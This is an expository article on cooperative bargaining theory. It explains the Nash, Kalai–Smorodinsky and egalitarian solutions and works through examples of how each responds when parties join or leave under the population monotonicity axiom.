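# Population monotonicity and the egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solutions when parties join or leave

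## Bargaining problems and the three solutions compared

Bargaining theory is the branch of game theory that studies how parties with conflicting interests settle on a single outcome when all of them would gain from agreeing. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks the outcome. The theory began with John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), which proposed maximizing the product of the parties' utilities. According to *Axiomatic theory of bargaining with a fixed number of agents* (1989), a survey chapter by William Thomson and Terje Lensberg, economists and game theorists often saw Nash's rule as the main solution, if not the only one, until the mid-1970s. Two rivals based on the same model then appeared. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives every party the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for, and the egalitarian solution gives every party the same utility. Unlike Nash's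 rule, both satisfy population monotonicity, which requires that no party already present gains when a newcomer joins without bringing new resources.

### From a negotiation to a set of utilities

Nash considered two people who can collaborate in more than one way, such as a monopolist and a single buyer, or an employer and a labour union. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) uses the example of a negotiation between the European Union and a country that wants to join. They must agree on the tariff the country will charge on imports from the Union during accession. The country wants a high tariff and the Union wants a low one, but both prefer any tariff to a breakdown, after which the old tariff stays and the country does not join.

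The theory describes outcomes only by the parties' utilities. A party's utility is a number for each outcome, higher for outcomes it likes better. Utilities also reflect attitudes to risk, because Nash used John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's construction, in which the utility of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its prizes. These utilities have no natural zero or unit, because if u describes a party's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b. Nash fixed the zero at the outcome where the parties reach no agreement. The unit remains arbitrary, and the three solutions differ in whether the outcome can depend on it.

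For n parties, an outcome is a list of n utilities, x = (x₁, …, xₙ). The feasible set S contains every list the parties can obtain together, and the disagreement point, here always (0, …, 0), is what they get without an agreement. Every other point of S needs everyone's consent, so any party can cause disagreement by refusing. In the model in *Fairness in Bargaining and the Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution* (Rachmilevitch, 2011), S contains only utilities of zero or more and is closed, bounded, convex and comprehensive. Because S is closed and bounded, a highest point exists whenever a rule requires one. Another usual assumption is that some feasible outcome is better than disagreement for everybody, since otherwise there is little to bargain about.

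Convexity means that the straight line between any two feasible points stays inside S. Lotteries make S convex. Kıbrıs imagines a couple who cannot agree whether to spend Sunday in the park or at the movies. If they toss a coin, each person's utility from the toss is the average of that person's utilities from the two outings, so the toss gives the midpoint of the line between the two outcomes. Lotteries with other odds give the other points on the line.

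Comprehensiveness means that, from any feasible outcome, any party's utility can be lowered, to as little as zero, without affecting the others. This assumption is technical. Without it, a rule that requires equal utilities can select an outcome even when another feasible outcome would make every party better off.

Because a problem is reduced to S, two negotiations with the same feasible set get the same answer, even if one concerns a tariff and the other an inheritance. This feature is usually called welfarism, and Kıbrıs notes that it has drawn criticism and that every rule in his survey has it. He also distinguishes two readings of a solution. Nash offered his as a prediction of what rational bargainers would agree on, but a solution can also be read as a recommendation, of the kind an arbitrator might make, and judged by whether it is a good compromise.

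### The formulas

The Nash solution for any number of parties is

N(S) = the outcome x in S with the largest product x₁ · x₂ · … · xₙ.

Because S is convex, only one outcome maximizes the product of the parties' utilities. Whether a move raises this product depends on the percentage changes in their utilities. If a small move along the edge of S raises party 1's utility by 5 percent and lowers party 2's by 3 percent, the product rises, so the starting point was not the Nash outcome.

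The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution needs one more ingredient, the ideal point a(S) = (a₁(S), …, aₙ(S)), where aᵢ(S) is the highest utility that party i gets anywhere in S. The ideal point is a list of separate best cases, and usually the parties cannot reach them all at once. The solution goes as far towards it as S allows:

K(S) = λ · a(S), with λ the largest number for which λ · a(S) is in S.

Howard Raiffa proposed the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution for two parties in 1953, as a way for an impartial arbiter to settle a dispute. It is named after Kalai and Smorodinsky because their 1975 paper, *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, gave a set of axioms that only this solution satisfies.

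The egalitarian solution ignores the ideal point and moves out from zero along the line of equal utilities:

E(S) = (t, …, t), with t the largest number for which (t, …, t) is in S.

The egalitarian solution comes from *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (Kalai, 1977), where it belongs to a family of rules that divide the gains in some fixed ratio. For the egalitarian solution, that ratio is one to one. Its formula coincides with the Kalai–Smorodinsky formula when each party's utility is scaled so that its ideal utility equals 1.

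A fourth rule, leximin, raises the worst-off party's utility as far as possible, then does the same for the next worst-off without lowering the first party's, and so on.

### A problem on which all three differ

Suppose two parties divide three units of a good. Each unit gives one unit of utility to the party that receives it, except that party 2 has no use for more than one unit. The feasible set contains all nonnegative utility pairs (x₁, x₂) with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 3 and x₂ ≤ 1. Its corners are (0, 0), (3, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 1).

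The Nash outcome is the corner (2, 1), where the product x₁ · x₂ reaches its maximum of 2 and party 2 gets everything it can use. Moving a tenth of a unit from party 2 to party 1 would reduce party 2's utility by 10 percent and raise party 1's by only 5 percent. Without the cap on party 2, the product would be largest at (1.5, 1.5).

The ideal point is (3, 1). Multiplying it by λ gives utilities that sum to 4λ, which reaches the limit of 3 when λ = 3/4, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome is (2.25, 0.75). Each party gets three quarters of its best case. Party 2 gets a quarter of a unit less than in the Nash outcome because party 1's best case is three times as large as party 2's.

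The egalitarian outcome is (1, 1), because the rule requires equal utilities and party 2's cannot exceed 1. This leaves one unit of the good unused. The outcome is weakly Pareto-optimal, since no feasible outcome is better for both parties, but it is not Pareto-optimal, since (2, 1) is better for party 1 and no worse for party 2. Leximin selects (2, 1), because it first maximizes the worse-off party's utility and then the other's.

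*A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem* (Steinerberger, 2026) shows that, for two parties, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky outcomes are never more than √5/6 (about 0.373) apart in straight-line distance when utilities are scaled so that each party's ideal is 1. On that scale, the two outcomes above are (0.67, 1) and (0.75, 0.75), about 0.26 apart. If the total is reduced from three units to two, the distance reaches this maximum, with the Nash outcome at (1, 1) and the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome at (1.33, 0.67) in the original units.

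The egalitarian outcome can be much further off. If the total is 1,000 units and party 2 has the same cap, the outcome is still (1, 1). Party 1 then gets a thousandth of what it could have had, while the other two rules give it about 999 units.

### The axioms

Theorists compare solutions by the axioms, or general requirements, they satisfy. The table lists the standard axioms for a fixed group of parties.

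| Axiom | Requirement | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak Pareto-optimality | No feasible outcome is better for every party | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pareto-optimality | No feasible outcome is better for some party and worse for none | Yes | With two parties; can fail with three or more | No |
| Symmetry | If exchanging the parties leaves the feasible set as it was, all get the same utility | Yes | Yes | Yes |
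| Anonymity | Exchanging the parties' names exchanges their utilities and changes nothing else | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scale invariance | Changing the units of one party's utility changes the outcome only by that change of units | Yes | Yes | No |
| Continuity | A small change in the feasible set never makes the outcome jump | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Removing feasible outcomes that the rule did not choose leaves the choice unchanged | Yes | No | Yes |

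Nash proved that only his rule satisfies weak Pareto-optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and independence of irrelevant alternatives. The three-unit example illustrates his argument. Doubling the unit of party 1's utility turns the Nash outcome (2, 1) into (1, 1). Every feasible point now has utilities that add up to 2 or less, so the feasible set fits inside the triangle of all points with that property. Because the triangle is symmetric, symmetry and weak Pareto-optimality require the rule to choose (1, 1) from it. Cutting the triangle back to the feasible set removes only outcomes that the rule had not chosen, so by independence the choice stays at (1, 1). By scale invariance, the choice in the original units is (2, 1). The same construction works for every feasible set because feasible sets are convex.

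Unlike the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, the egalitarian solution is not scale invariant. In Kıbrıs's tariff example, the tariff t ranges from 0 to 1, the Union's utility is 1 − t, and the candidate country's utility is t. All three rules choose t = 1/2. Doubling the Union's utility to 2(1 − t) leaves its preferences unchanged. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky tariffs stay at 1/2, but the egalitarian tariff rises to 2/3.

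The egalitarian rule therefore assumes that a unit of one party's utility means the same as a unit of another's. Its outcome depends on an arbitrary choice of units if nothing supports that comparison, but a scale-invariant rule ignores relevant information if something does. All three solutions also depend on the parties' attitudes to risk. If the candidate becomes more risk-averse, with a utility of √t, the tariff falls to 1/3 under the Nash solution and to 0.38 under the other two.

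Independence of irrelevant alternatives drew criticism early. In the division of three units, suppose that party 2 can use up to three. The problem is then symmetric, and all three solutions give (1.5, 1.5). If party 2's capacity falls to two, that outcome is still feasible, and the Nash and egalitarian solutions still select it. The Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome moves to (1.8, 1.2) because the ideal point has moved from (3, 3) to (3, 2).

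Defenders of the axiom regard the removed outcomes as irrelevant because nobody had chosen them. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa objected in 1957 that removing outcomes can favour one party over another, and that the chosen outcome should then change. Thomson (2022) reports in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining* that Nash had expressed some misgivings by 1953. Thomson prefers the name "contraction independence", which does not prejudge whether the removed outcomes were irrelevant.

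Kalai and Smorodinsky replace the disputed axiom with individual monotonicity, which requires that a party not lose when the feasible set grows and the other parties' ideal utilities stay the same. The Nash solution can violate this. For example, the Nash outcome is (3, 3) in the set with corners (0, 0), (4, 0), (3, 3) and (0, 4). Suppose the set grows to one with corners (0, 0), (4, 0), (4, 2.8) and (0, 4). Both ideal utilities are still 4, and the most party 2 can get is at least as high as before at every level of party 1's utility, and higher at most levels. Yet the Nash outcome moves to (4, 2.8), so party 2 loses. The Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome rises for both parties, from (3, 3) to about (3.08, 3.08).

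Only the egalitarian solution never lowers anyone's utility when the feasible set grows, even if the ideal point changes. When party 2's capacity in the three-unit problem rises from one to two, party 1's utility falls from 2 to 1.5 under the Nash solution and from 2.25 to 1.8 under Kalai–Smorodinsky. Under the egalitarian solution, both parties' utilities rise from 1 to 1.5.

### Three or more parties

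Nash's theorem extends to larger groups, but Roth's *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games* showed that the theorem of Kalai and Smorodinsky does not. Suppose parties 1 and 2 divide one unit, so that x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, and party 3 can have up to one unit of something that neither of them wants, so that x₃ ≤ 1. The ideal point is (1, 1, 1) and the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome is (1/2, 1/2, 1/2). Party 3 could have a full unit without reducing the others' shares, but the rule gives it only half because parties 1 and 2 cannot both get more than half of their ideal payoffs.

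Roth proved that with three or more parties, no rule can be Pareto-optimal and symmetric and also protect every party from losing when the feasible set grows but the ideal point stays the same. Suppose the problem just described is enlarged so that the three utilities may add up to 2 and none may exceed 1. The larger problem is symmetric, so a Pareto-optimal and symmetric rule gives each party 2/3. In the smaller problem, any Pareto-optimal rule gives party 3 a full unit. Party 3 therefore loses from the enlargement, even though the ideal point is unchanged. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives up full Pareto-optimality, but it remains weakly Pareto-optimal as long as the parties can throw utility away.

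Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, instead kept efficiency and weakened the monotonicity condition. The resulting solution applies leximin to the fraction of ideal utility each party receives. In the example it gives (1/2, 1/2, 1). Goel and Krishnaswamy (2018), in *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution*, describe a three-party problem in which the loss is smaller. The Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome is (0.6, 0.6, 0.6), although (0.6, 0.6, 0.7) is feasible, and leximin picks the latter. They note that the two rules coincide when there are two parties with equal ideal utilities.

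Leximin can repair the egalitarian solution in the same way, as it did in the three-unit problem, but the resulting solution is not continuous. If the cap x₂ ≤ 1 becomes x₂ ≤ 1 − 0.01x₁, each unit party 1 gains lowers party 2's maximum by a hundredth of a unit. The equal outcome is then about (0.99, 0.99), and leximin selects it, because any further gain for party 1 would push party 2 below that level. Under the original cap, the leximin outcome is (2, 1). An error in measuring the utilities could easily produce this small a change in the cap, yet the change roughly doubles party 1's utility. The egalitarian outcome only moves from about (0.99, 0.99) to (1, 1). This continuity is a respectable reason to accept weak Pareto-optimality, even though a unit that party 1 could use may go unused.

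### What the axioms leave open

Thomson distinguishes axioms that apply to a single problem from axioms that relate the outcomes of different problems. The two Pareto conditions and symmetry are of the first kind. Anonymity, scale invariance, continuity and independence of irrelevant alternatives are of the second kind, but they only relate problems with the same number of parties.

No axiom in the table connects problems with different numbers of parties. A rule could therefore use the Nash solution for groups of odd size and the egalitarian solution for groups of even size and still satisfy weak Pareto-optimality, symmetry, anonymity, continuity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. Such a rule would be implausible, since a single arrival would switch the whole group from one principle of division to another.

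## The population monotonicity axiom

A rule that uses the egalitarian solution for even-sized groups and the Nash solution for odd-sized ones can make one incumbent better off and another worse off when a newcomer arrives, even if the newcomer competes with neither of them. Suppose parties 1 and 2 can obtain any utilities with x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 3. The egalitarian solution gives them (1, 1). Party 3 then joins and can get up to one unit of utility from something the others do not want. The group is now odd-sized, so the rule maximizes the product of the three utilities and selects (1.5, 0.75, 1). Party 1 gains half a unit and party 2 loses a quarter.

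In *The Fair Division of a Fixed Supply Among a Growing Population* (1983), Thomson introduced an axiom that excludes such effects. Work on fair division usually assumed a fixed number of parties, but he let the number grow while the supply stayed the same. His motivation was that if a group has to make sacrifices to support an additional party, everybody should contribute. *Population Monotonicity and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (1989), a book chapter on the axiom, describes this as a form of solidarity. The newcomer's claims are as legitimate as everyone else's, and meeting them typically requires sacrifices from some incumbents. The axiom prevents other incumbents from ending up better off than before.

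Many rules satisfy the axiom, including the one that always gives everybody zero, so it must be combined with other axioms to single out a solution. With scale invariance and a few standard axioms, it yields the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Replacing scale invariance with independence of irrelevant alternatives yields the egalitarian solution. *Problems of fair division and the Egalitarian solution*, a companion paper by Thomson (1983), and the chapter *Population Monotonicity and the Egalitarian solution* (1989) cover the egalitarian solution.

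### The formal statement

Let P be the original group, facing the feasible set S, and let Q be a larger group that contains P and faces T. The section of T for P contains every list of utilities that the members of P can obtain in T while the newcomers get zero. A rule F is population monotonic if it meets this condition for all such groups and feasible sets:

If the section of T for P equals S, then Fᵢ(T) ≤ Fᵢ(S) for every party i in P.

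Holding the newcomers at zero does not limit the utilities the incumbents can reach in T. Because T is comprehensive, lowering the newcomers' utilities to zero while keeping the incumbents' utilities unchanged gives another point in T. The section therefore contains every combination of utilities the incumbents can reach in T, whatever the newcomers receive.

In the earlier example, there are three units of a good, and party 2 can use at most one. Now party 3 joins and can use all three units. The new feasible set requires x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 3 and x₂ ≤ 1, and setting x₃ to zero gives back the original set.

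| Solution | Parties 1 and 2 | Parties 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | (2, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (2.25, 0.75) | (1.29, 0.43, 1.29) |
| Egalitarian | (1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |

No incumbent gains under any of the three solutions, but their losses differ. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, each incumbent keeps four sevenths of what it had. Under the egalitarian solution, neither loses anything, because party 3 gets the unit that had gone unused. Under the Nash solution, only party 1 loses. The formal axiom allows this outcome because it only forbids gains, which makes it weaker than a requirement that every incumbent contribute. The Nash solution satisfies the axiom when the parties divide a single good, as here, but not in general when there are two or more goods, according to *Monotonicity properties of bargaining solutions when applied to economics*.

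### Why the egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions comply

Suppose the egalitarian solution gives every party in T utility t. Lowering the newcomers' utilities to zero leaves each incumbent with t and gives a point in the section, which is S, so S contains the outcome (t, …, t) for the incumbents. The egalitarian outcome in S is the highest one with equal utilities, so every incumbent had at least t before the newcomers arrived.

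The proof for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also uses the fact that the newcomers' arrival does not change the incumbents' ideal utilities. Lowering the newcomers' utilities to zero at the outcome in T that is best for incumbent i leaves i's utility unchanged and gives a point in S, so i could already get that much in S. It could not get more, because T contains every outcome of S with zeros added for the newcomers.

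The Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome in T gives each incumbent i the utility λ · aᵢ(T), which therefore equals λ · aᵢ(S). Setting the newcomers' utilities to zero gives a point of S on the line from the origin to the ideal point of S. The Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome in S is the highest point of S on that line, so every incumbent had at least λ times its ideal utility before the newcomers arrived.

The proofs also show how the two solutions spread a loss. Under each, the incumbents' utilities fall along a straight line through the origin, so all incumbents keep the same fraction of their earlier utility. If one incumbent loses utility, so does every incumbent whose utility was positive. Thomson's original motivation therefore holds literally for both solutions, although the axiom requires less.

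### Why the axiom excludes mixed effects

If a rule is weakly Pareto-optimal, an arrival that leaves the incumbents' opportunities unchanged cannot benefit all of them. If every incumbent got more in T than in S, reducing the newcomers' utilities to zero would give a point in S that every incumbent prefers to the outcome the rule chose from S, which weak Pareto-optimality rules out.

At least one incumbent therefore fails to gain. If the rule is fully Pareto-optimal, one incumbent can gain only if another loses. The axiom thus concerns cases in which some incumbents would gain but others would not. Thomson (2007), in *Fair Allocation Rules*, derives it from a more general idea of solidarity, which is that a change for which nobody in the group is responsible should affect everybody's welfare in the same direction. When more parties share a fixed supply, efficiency implies that the incumbents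 cannot all gain, so under solidarity none of them should.

Ordinary markets can violate this principle. For example, a group might own 100 loaves of bread and 100 bottles of wine, divide both equally, and then trade at prices at which supply equals demand. Party 1 always consumes three loaves with each bottle, and party 2 always consumes three bottles with each loaf. If only these two are present, each starts with 50 loaves and 50 bottles, and they trade at a rate of one loaf per bottle. Party 1 gives party 2 25 bottles for 25 loaves, so party 1 ends with 75 loaves and 25 bottles, and party 2 with 25 loaves and 75 bottles.

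Now party 3 joins and wants only wine. Each party starts with a third of the supply, and the price of a bottle rises from one loaf to about 14. Party 1 sells fewer than four bottles for about 55 loaves and ends with about 88 loaves and 29 bottles, more of both than it had before. Party 2 falls to about 12 loaves and 35 bottles, less than half its earlier consumption. Party 3 gets the remaining 36 bottles.

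Party 1's gain does reflect a real change in scarcity, as a defender of the market could point out, but party 1 did nothing to cause that change and has no special title to the wine it sells. It holds a third of the common supply because the rule gave it that share. Party 2 has an equal title but bears the loss from both the newcomer's arrival and party 1's gain. The market defense would be stronger if party 1 had made the wine.

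Thomson illustrates the violation with a three-party economy of the same kind. The violation depends on how rigidly people combine the goods. If the goods are substitutes in a suitable sense and people buy more of each as they grow richer, the market rule satisfies the axiom. Thomson also reports Kim's 2004 theorem that, on a broad class of economies, no efficient rule can both satisfy population monotonicity and ensure that nobody prefers another party's bundle to their own. Kim's proof requires at least eight parties. The axiom can therefore conflict with other attractive ideas of fairness, and solidarity alone is not enough to decide which to give up.

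### When a party leaves

The same inequality applies to departures. Suppose group Q faces T, some members leave, and the remaining group P faces the section of T. Population monotonicity then requires that nobody who stays is worse off. Thomson states the axiom in this direction in *Fair Allocation Rules*, where if some members leave and the rest divide the whole supply, each remaining member must find their new share at least as good as their old one.

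This reading assumes that the departing parties give up their claims and leave all the resources behind, as an heir does when renouncing an inheritance. If three heirs would each have received a third of the estate and one renounces, the other two receive half each. If the third heir had instead taken a third of the estate and left, the other two would have gained nothing.

The two readings are equivalent, but the case for the axiom may be easier to see with departures. When a party gives up its claim, the others can still do everything they could before, and there is one fewer claim to meet. It would be strange for anyone who stays to lose from this. Yet if the wine drinker gives up its claim, party 1's share falls from 88 loaves to 75.

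Party 1 therefore has an interest in keeping the wine drinker in the group, and would have had an interest in recruiting one. Under a population monotonic rule, no incumbent can gain by bringing in claimants who add nothing to what the incumbents can do. This protection matters whenever incumbents can influence who counts as a party.

### What "no new resources" excludes

The phrase "no new resources" is a slightly inaccurate summary of the formal condition, which concerns the incumbents' opportunities. If a newcomer brings a resource that nobody else can use, the section of T still equals S. Party 3 in the opening example is such a newcomer, so the axiom applies there.

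The condition fails if the newcomer makes new outcomes possible or removes outcomes that the incumbents could already reach. Thomson (2009), in *Axiomatic theory of bargaining with a variable population*, acknowledges that newcomers may bring resources or affect the incumbents' alternatives. He claims only that we can learn something important about the merits of different solutions from the case of fixed opportunities.

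That claim is reasonable, because the fixed case separates the effect of adding a claimant from the effects of anything else the newcomer changes. But the restriction to this case also limits what the axiom can establish, since many real arrivals alter the incumbents' options, and a rule that works well in the fixed case may work badly when they do.

### Newcomers who bring resources

Suppose two parties share three units of a good that both can use without limit, and a third party joins with three more units. All three solutions then raise each incumbent's share from 1.5 to 2 units. This outcome is consistent with solidarity because the incumbents share the gain, as they would have shared a loss.

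When arrivals expand opportunities, the natural requirement is that no incumbent loses, which reverses the original axiom. Much of the research on this requirement uses games with transferable utility, in which each coalition has a worth, the amount of money that its members can earn by themselves and divide as they like. Sprumont (1990), in *Population monotonic allocation schemes for cooperative games with transferable utility*, gave the requirement its standard form. A population monotonic allocation scheme specifies how each possible coalition divides its worth, so that no member receives less when the coalition grows. The term "population monotonicity" now covers both the original axiom and its reverse, and readers can tell which one an author means only from the kind of arrival under discussion.

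Some games have no such scheme. In *Population Lorenz-Monotonic Allocation Schemes for TU-games*, Izquierdo, Montes and Rafels credit Sprumont with proving this for markets with at least two sellers and two buyers, where every seller can trade profitably with every buyer. In a simple case, parties 1 and 2 each own one left glove, and parties 3 and 4 each own one right glove. A matching pair is worth 1, and anything else is worth nothing.

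Suppose a scheme exists, and consider the coalition of parties 1, 2 and 3, which is worth 1. Parties 1 and 3 could already share 1 as a pair, and neither may receive less when party 2 joins, so party 2 receives nothing. Parties 2 and 3 could also share 1 as a pair, so by the same reasoning party 1 receives nothing in the three-party coalition. Party 1 cannot have lost when party 2 joined, so it also received nothing in its pair with party 3. If party 4 joins that pair instead of party 2, the same argument shows that party 3 received nothing in the pair. But the pair is worth 1, so parties 1 and 3 cannot both have received nothing, and no such scheme exists.

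A newcomer who brings a resource can still compete with an incumbent. For example, a second owner of a left glove helps the owners of right gloves but hurts the first owner of a left glove.

The prospects are better in convex games, in which a party adds at least as much to a large coalition as to any smaller coalition inside it. Sprumont showed that the Shapley value meets the reversed requirement in these games. The Shapley value pays each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the parties could join. Other respected rules fail the requirement even in convex games, including the nucleolus, as Sonmez (2014) shows in *Population-Monotonicity of the Nucleolus on a Class of Public Good Problems*. The nucleolus makes the most dissatisfied coalition as little dissatisfied as possible, then does the same for the next, and so on. A coalition's dissatisfaction is its worth minus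 what its members receive.

In his example, single parties are worth nothing, pairs are worth 1 and triples are worth 2, except that parties 2, 3 and 4 together are worth 5. All four are worth 6. Before party 4 arrives, the nucleolus gives the other three 2/3 each. Afterwards, the shares of parties 2 and 3 rise to 11/6 each, but party 1's share falls to 1/2, even though the total has tripled. Under the Shapley value, party 1's share rises from 2/3 to 3/4, because it contributes 1 to any coalition that already has a member.

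Sonmez proves that the nucleolus does satisfy population monotonicity when airlines with different needs share the cost of a runway long enough for all of them, so no airline's fee rises when another joins. *Population monotonicity and egalitarianism* (2025) identifies exactly the games in which the axiom is compatible with an egalitarian division that no coalition could improve on by itself. These include all convex games and some others.

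### Newcomers who bring a veto

In the bargaining model, any party can refuse an agreement and send everyone to the disagreement point. A newcomer may also have the narrower power to rule out particular outcomes, whatever else the agreement contains. In that case, the section of T is smaller than S.

Suppose parties 1 and 2 divide one unit, so that x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, and all three solutions give them 1/2 each. Party 3 then joins. It can get up to 1 from something the others do not want, but its presence rules out any outcome in which party 2 gets more than 1/2. The feasible outcomes now satisfy x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, x₂ ≤ 1/2 and x₃ ≤ 1.

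The incumbents' original division is still feasible after the veto. The Nash outcome becomes (1/2, 1/2, 1) and the egalitarian outcome (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), so neither incumbent gains or loses under either solution. The Kalai–Smorodinsky division between the incumbents changes because party 2's ideal utility has fallen from 1 to 1/2. The ideal point is now (1, 1/2, 1), and the highest feasible fraction of it is 2/3, so party 1's utility rises from 1/2 to 2/3 and party 2's falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

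This is consistent with population monotonicity, which does not apply when the incumbents' options have shrunk, but it conflicts with the idea of solidarity that motivates the axiom. Neither incumbent is responsible for the veto, yet one gains from it and the other loses. A supporter of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can answer that party 2's prospects have worsened and that a fair compromise should reflect this. That answer is coherent, but it means accepting that a newcomer can transfer utility between incumbents by ruling out outcomes that nobody had chosen.

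Only mild vetoes leave the Nash solution unaffected. If party 3 vetoes every outcome that gives party 2 more than 1/4, the Nash outcome becomes (3/4, 1/4, 1), and party 1 gains 0.25. The Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome becomes (4/5, 1/5, 4/5), and party 1 gains 0.3.

Only the egalitarian solution, which selects (1/4, 1/4, 1/4), keeps party 1 from gaining. It satisfies the axiom's inequality whenever the incumbents' options shrink, and the earlier proof needs almost no change. Let t again be the utility that everybody gets in T. With the newcomers at zero, the outcome (t, …, t) lies in the section of T. The section is now only a part of S, but the outcome is still in S, so every incumbent had at least t before the newcomers arrived.

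The corresponding proof for Kalai–Smorodinsky fails because it relies on unchanged ideal utilities. It still works if the veto lowers all the incumbents' ideal utilities in the same proportion, since the line from the origin to the ideal point then keeps its direction. A veto that lowers only one incumbent's ideal utility tilts that line in favour of the others.

The protection that the egalitarian solution offers has a drawback. Under the stricter veto, party 1 falls from 1/2 to 1/4, although it could have 3/4 without taking anything from anyone. Solidarity here means that party 1 loses along with party 2, even though its loss does not help party 2.

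Neither inequality is appropriate when an arrival expands some options and removes others. For economies with individually owned resources, Thomson proposes that the welfare of everybody present both before and after the change should move in the same direction. The egalitarian solution always satisfies this requirement in the bargaining model, because the incumbents have equal utilities both before and after the change.

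### Resource monotonicity and consistency

Resource monotonicity keeps the group fixed and requires that nobody lose when there is more to divide. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is population monotonic but not resource monotonic. In the three-unit problem, party 1 loses if the group acquires storage that lets party 2 use a second unit.

The converse can fail too. A rule could give pairs equal utilities but always give party 1 twice as much as each of the others in a group of three. More resources never hurt anyone under this rule. But if parties 1 and 2 divide one unit and party 3 joins with a separate unit that only it can use, party 1's utility rises from 1/2 to 2/3 and party 2's falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

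Consistency also concerns departures, but the departing parties take what the rule gave them. When the rule is applied to the remaining parties and what is left, it must give each of them the same utility as before. The Nash solution satisfies this requirement. If the remaining parties could increase the product of their own utilities while the departed parties' utilities stayed fixed, they would also increase the product for the whole group, which the Nash solution already maximizes.

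The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is not consistent. In the three-party division of three units, party 3 receives 1.29 units. If it leaves with its share, 1.71 units remain. Party 1's ideal utility drops from 3 to 1.71, while party 2's stays at 1, so the solution now gives them 1.08 and 0.63 units instead of 1.29 and 0.43.

The egalitarian solution can also violate consistency when the departing party was limiting what the others received. Suppose party 1 can get at most 1, while parties 2 and 3 can each get up to 2 regardless of what the others get. All three then receive 1, but once party 1 leaves with its 1, the other two rise to 2. Consistency is therefore a reason to prefer the Nash solution to both rules that satisfy population monotonicity.

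## Why the Nash solution violates the axiom, and where it does not

The Nash solution is consistent, unlike the egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, but it is not population monotonic. Three parties and two constraints are enough to produce a violation. The Nash solution satisfies the axiom when the parties share a single divisible good, or when they share many goods and each party's utility is the sum of the values of the goods it gets. It can violate the axiom when a party needs several goods together.

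### A newcomer who benefits an incumbent

Suppose parties 1 and 2 can obtain any utilities with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. The Nash solution gives them 1/2 each. Party 3 then joins and competes only with party 2, so the new feasible set contains all nonnegative utilities with

x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1.

If x₃ = 0, the second constraint reduces to x₂ ≤ 1, which the first constraint already implies. The incumbents' opportunities are therefore unchanged, and the axiom applies.

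For any given x₂, the product of the three utilities is largest when parties 1 and 3 each get 1 − x₂. The Nash solution therefore maximizes x₂(1 − x₂)². Its derivative is (1 − x₂)(1 − 3x₂), so the maximum is at x₂ = 1/3, and the outcome is (2/3, 1/3, 2/3). Party 1 gains 1/6, and party 2 loses the same amount.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions leave both incumbents' utilities unchanged. The two solutions coincide because every party's ideal utility is 1, and they give each party 1/2. This outcome is Pareto-optimal, so a solution can be efficient here without violating the axiom.

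The Nash solution violates the axiom because it maximizes the product of utilities, which depends on percentage changes. Suppose everyone has 1/2 and party 2 gives up 0.01, or 2 percent of its utility. Without party 3, party 1's gain of 2 percent offsets the loss, and the product is at its maximum. With party 3 present, the same concession raises two utilities by 2 percent each, so the product rises. It keeps rising as party 2 gives up more, until party 2 has only 1/3. At that point, giving up another 0.01 would lower party 2's utility by 3 percent and raise the other two by 1.5 percent each, so the gains would only offset the loss.

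Party 1's gain is a by-product of making room for party 3. Giving party 3 its 2/3 while holding party 1 at 1/2 would produce the outcome (1/2, 1/3, 2/3), which wastes a sixth of a unit that only party 1 can use.

More newcomers of the same kind make the effect larger. Suppose k of them join, each with its own constraint x₂ + xⱼ ≤ 1. Everyone except party 2 gets 1 − x₂, so the product is x₂(1 − x₂)ᵏ⁺¹. Its derivative is (1 − x₂)ᵏ(1 − (k + 2)x₂), and the maximum is at

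x₂ = 1/(k + 2), with x₁ = (k + 1)/(k + 2).

| Newcomers | Party 1 under Nash | Party 2 under Nash | Each incumbent under the other two solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 8 | 9/10 | 1/10 | 1/2 |

Each newcomer adds to the Nash product a factor that grows as x₂ falls, and party 1 takes whatever party 2 gives up. As k increases, party 1's utility approaches 1 and party 2's approaches zero. Party 1 benefits because the newcomers also gain when x₂ falls, although party 1 never deals with them.

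### Processors and memory

The example also describes users of a computer cluster with one unit of processors and one unit of memory. Party 1 needs only processors, party 3 needs only memory, and party 2 needs both in equal amounts. Before party 3 arrives, parties 1 and 2 split the processors equally, party 2 uses half of the memory, and the other half is idle. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions, party 3 takes the idle half.

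Under the Nash solution, party 3 also gets a sixth of the memory that party 2 had been using. Party 2 then has no use for a sixth of the processors, and these go to party 1.

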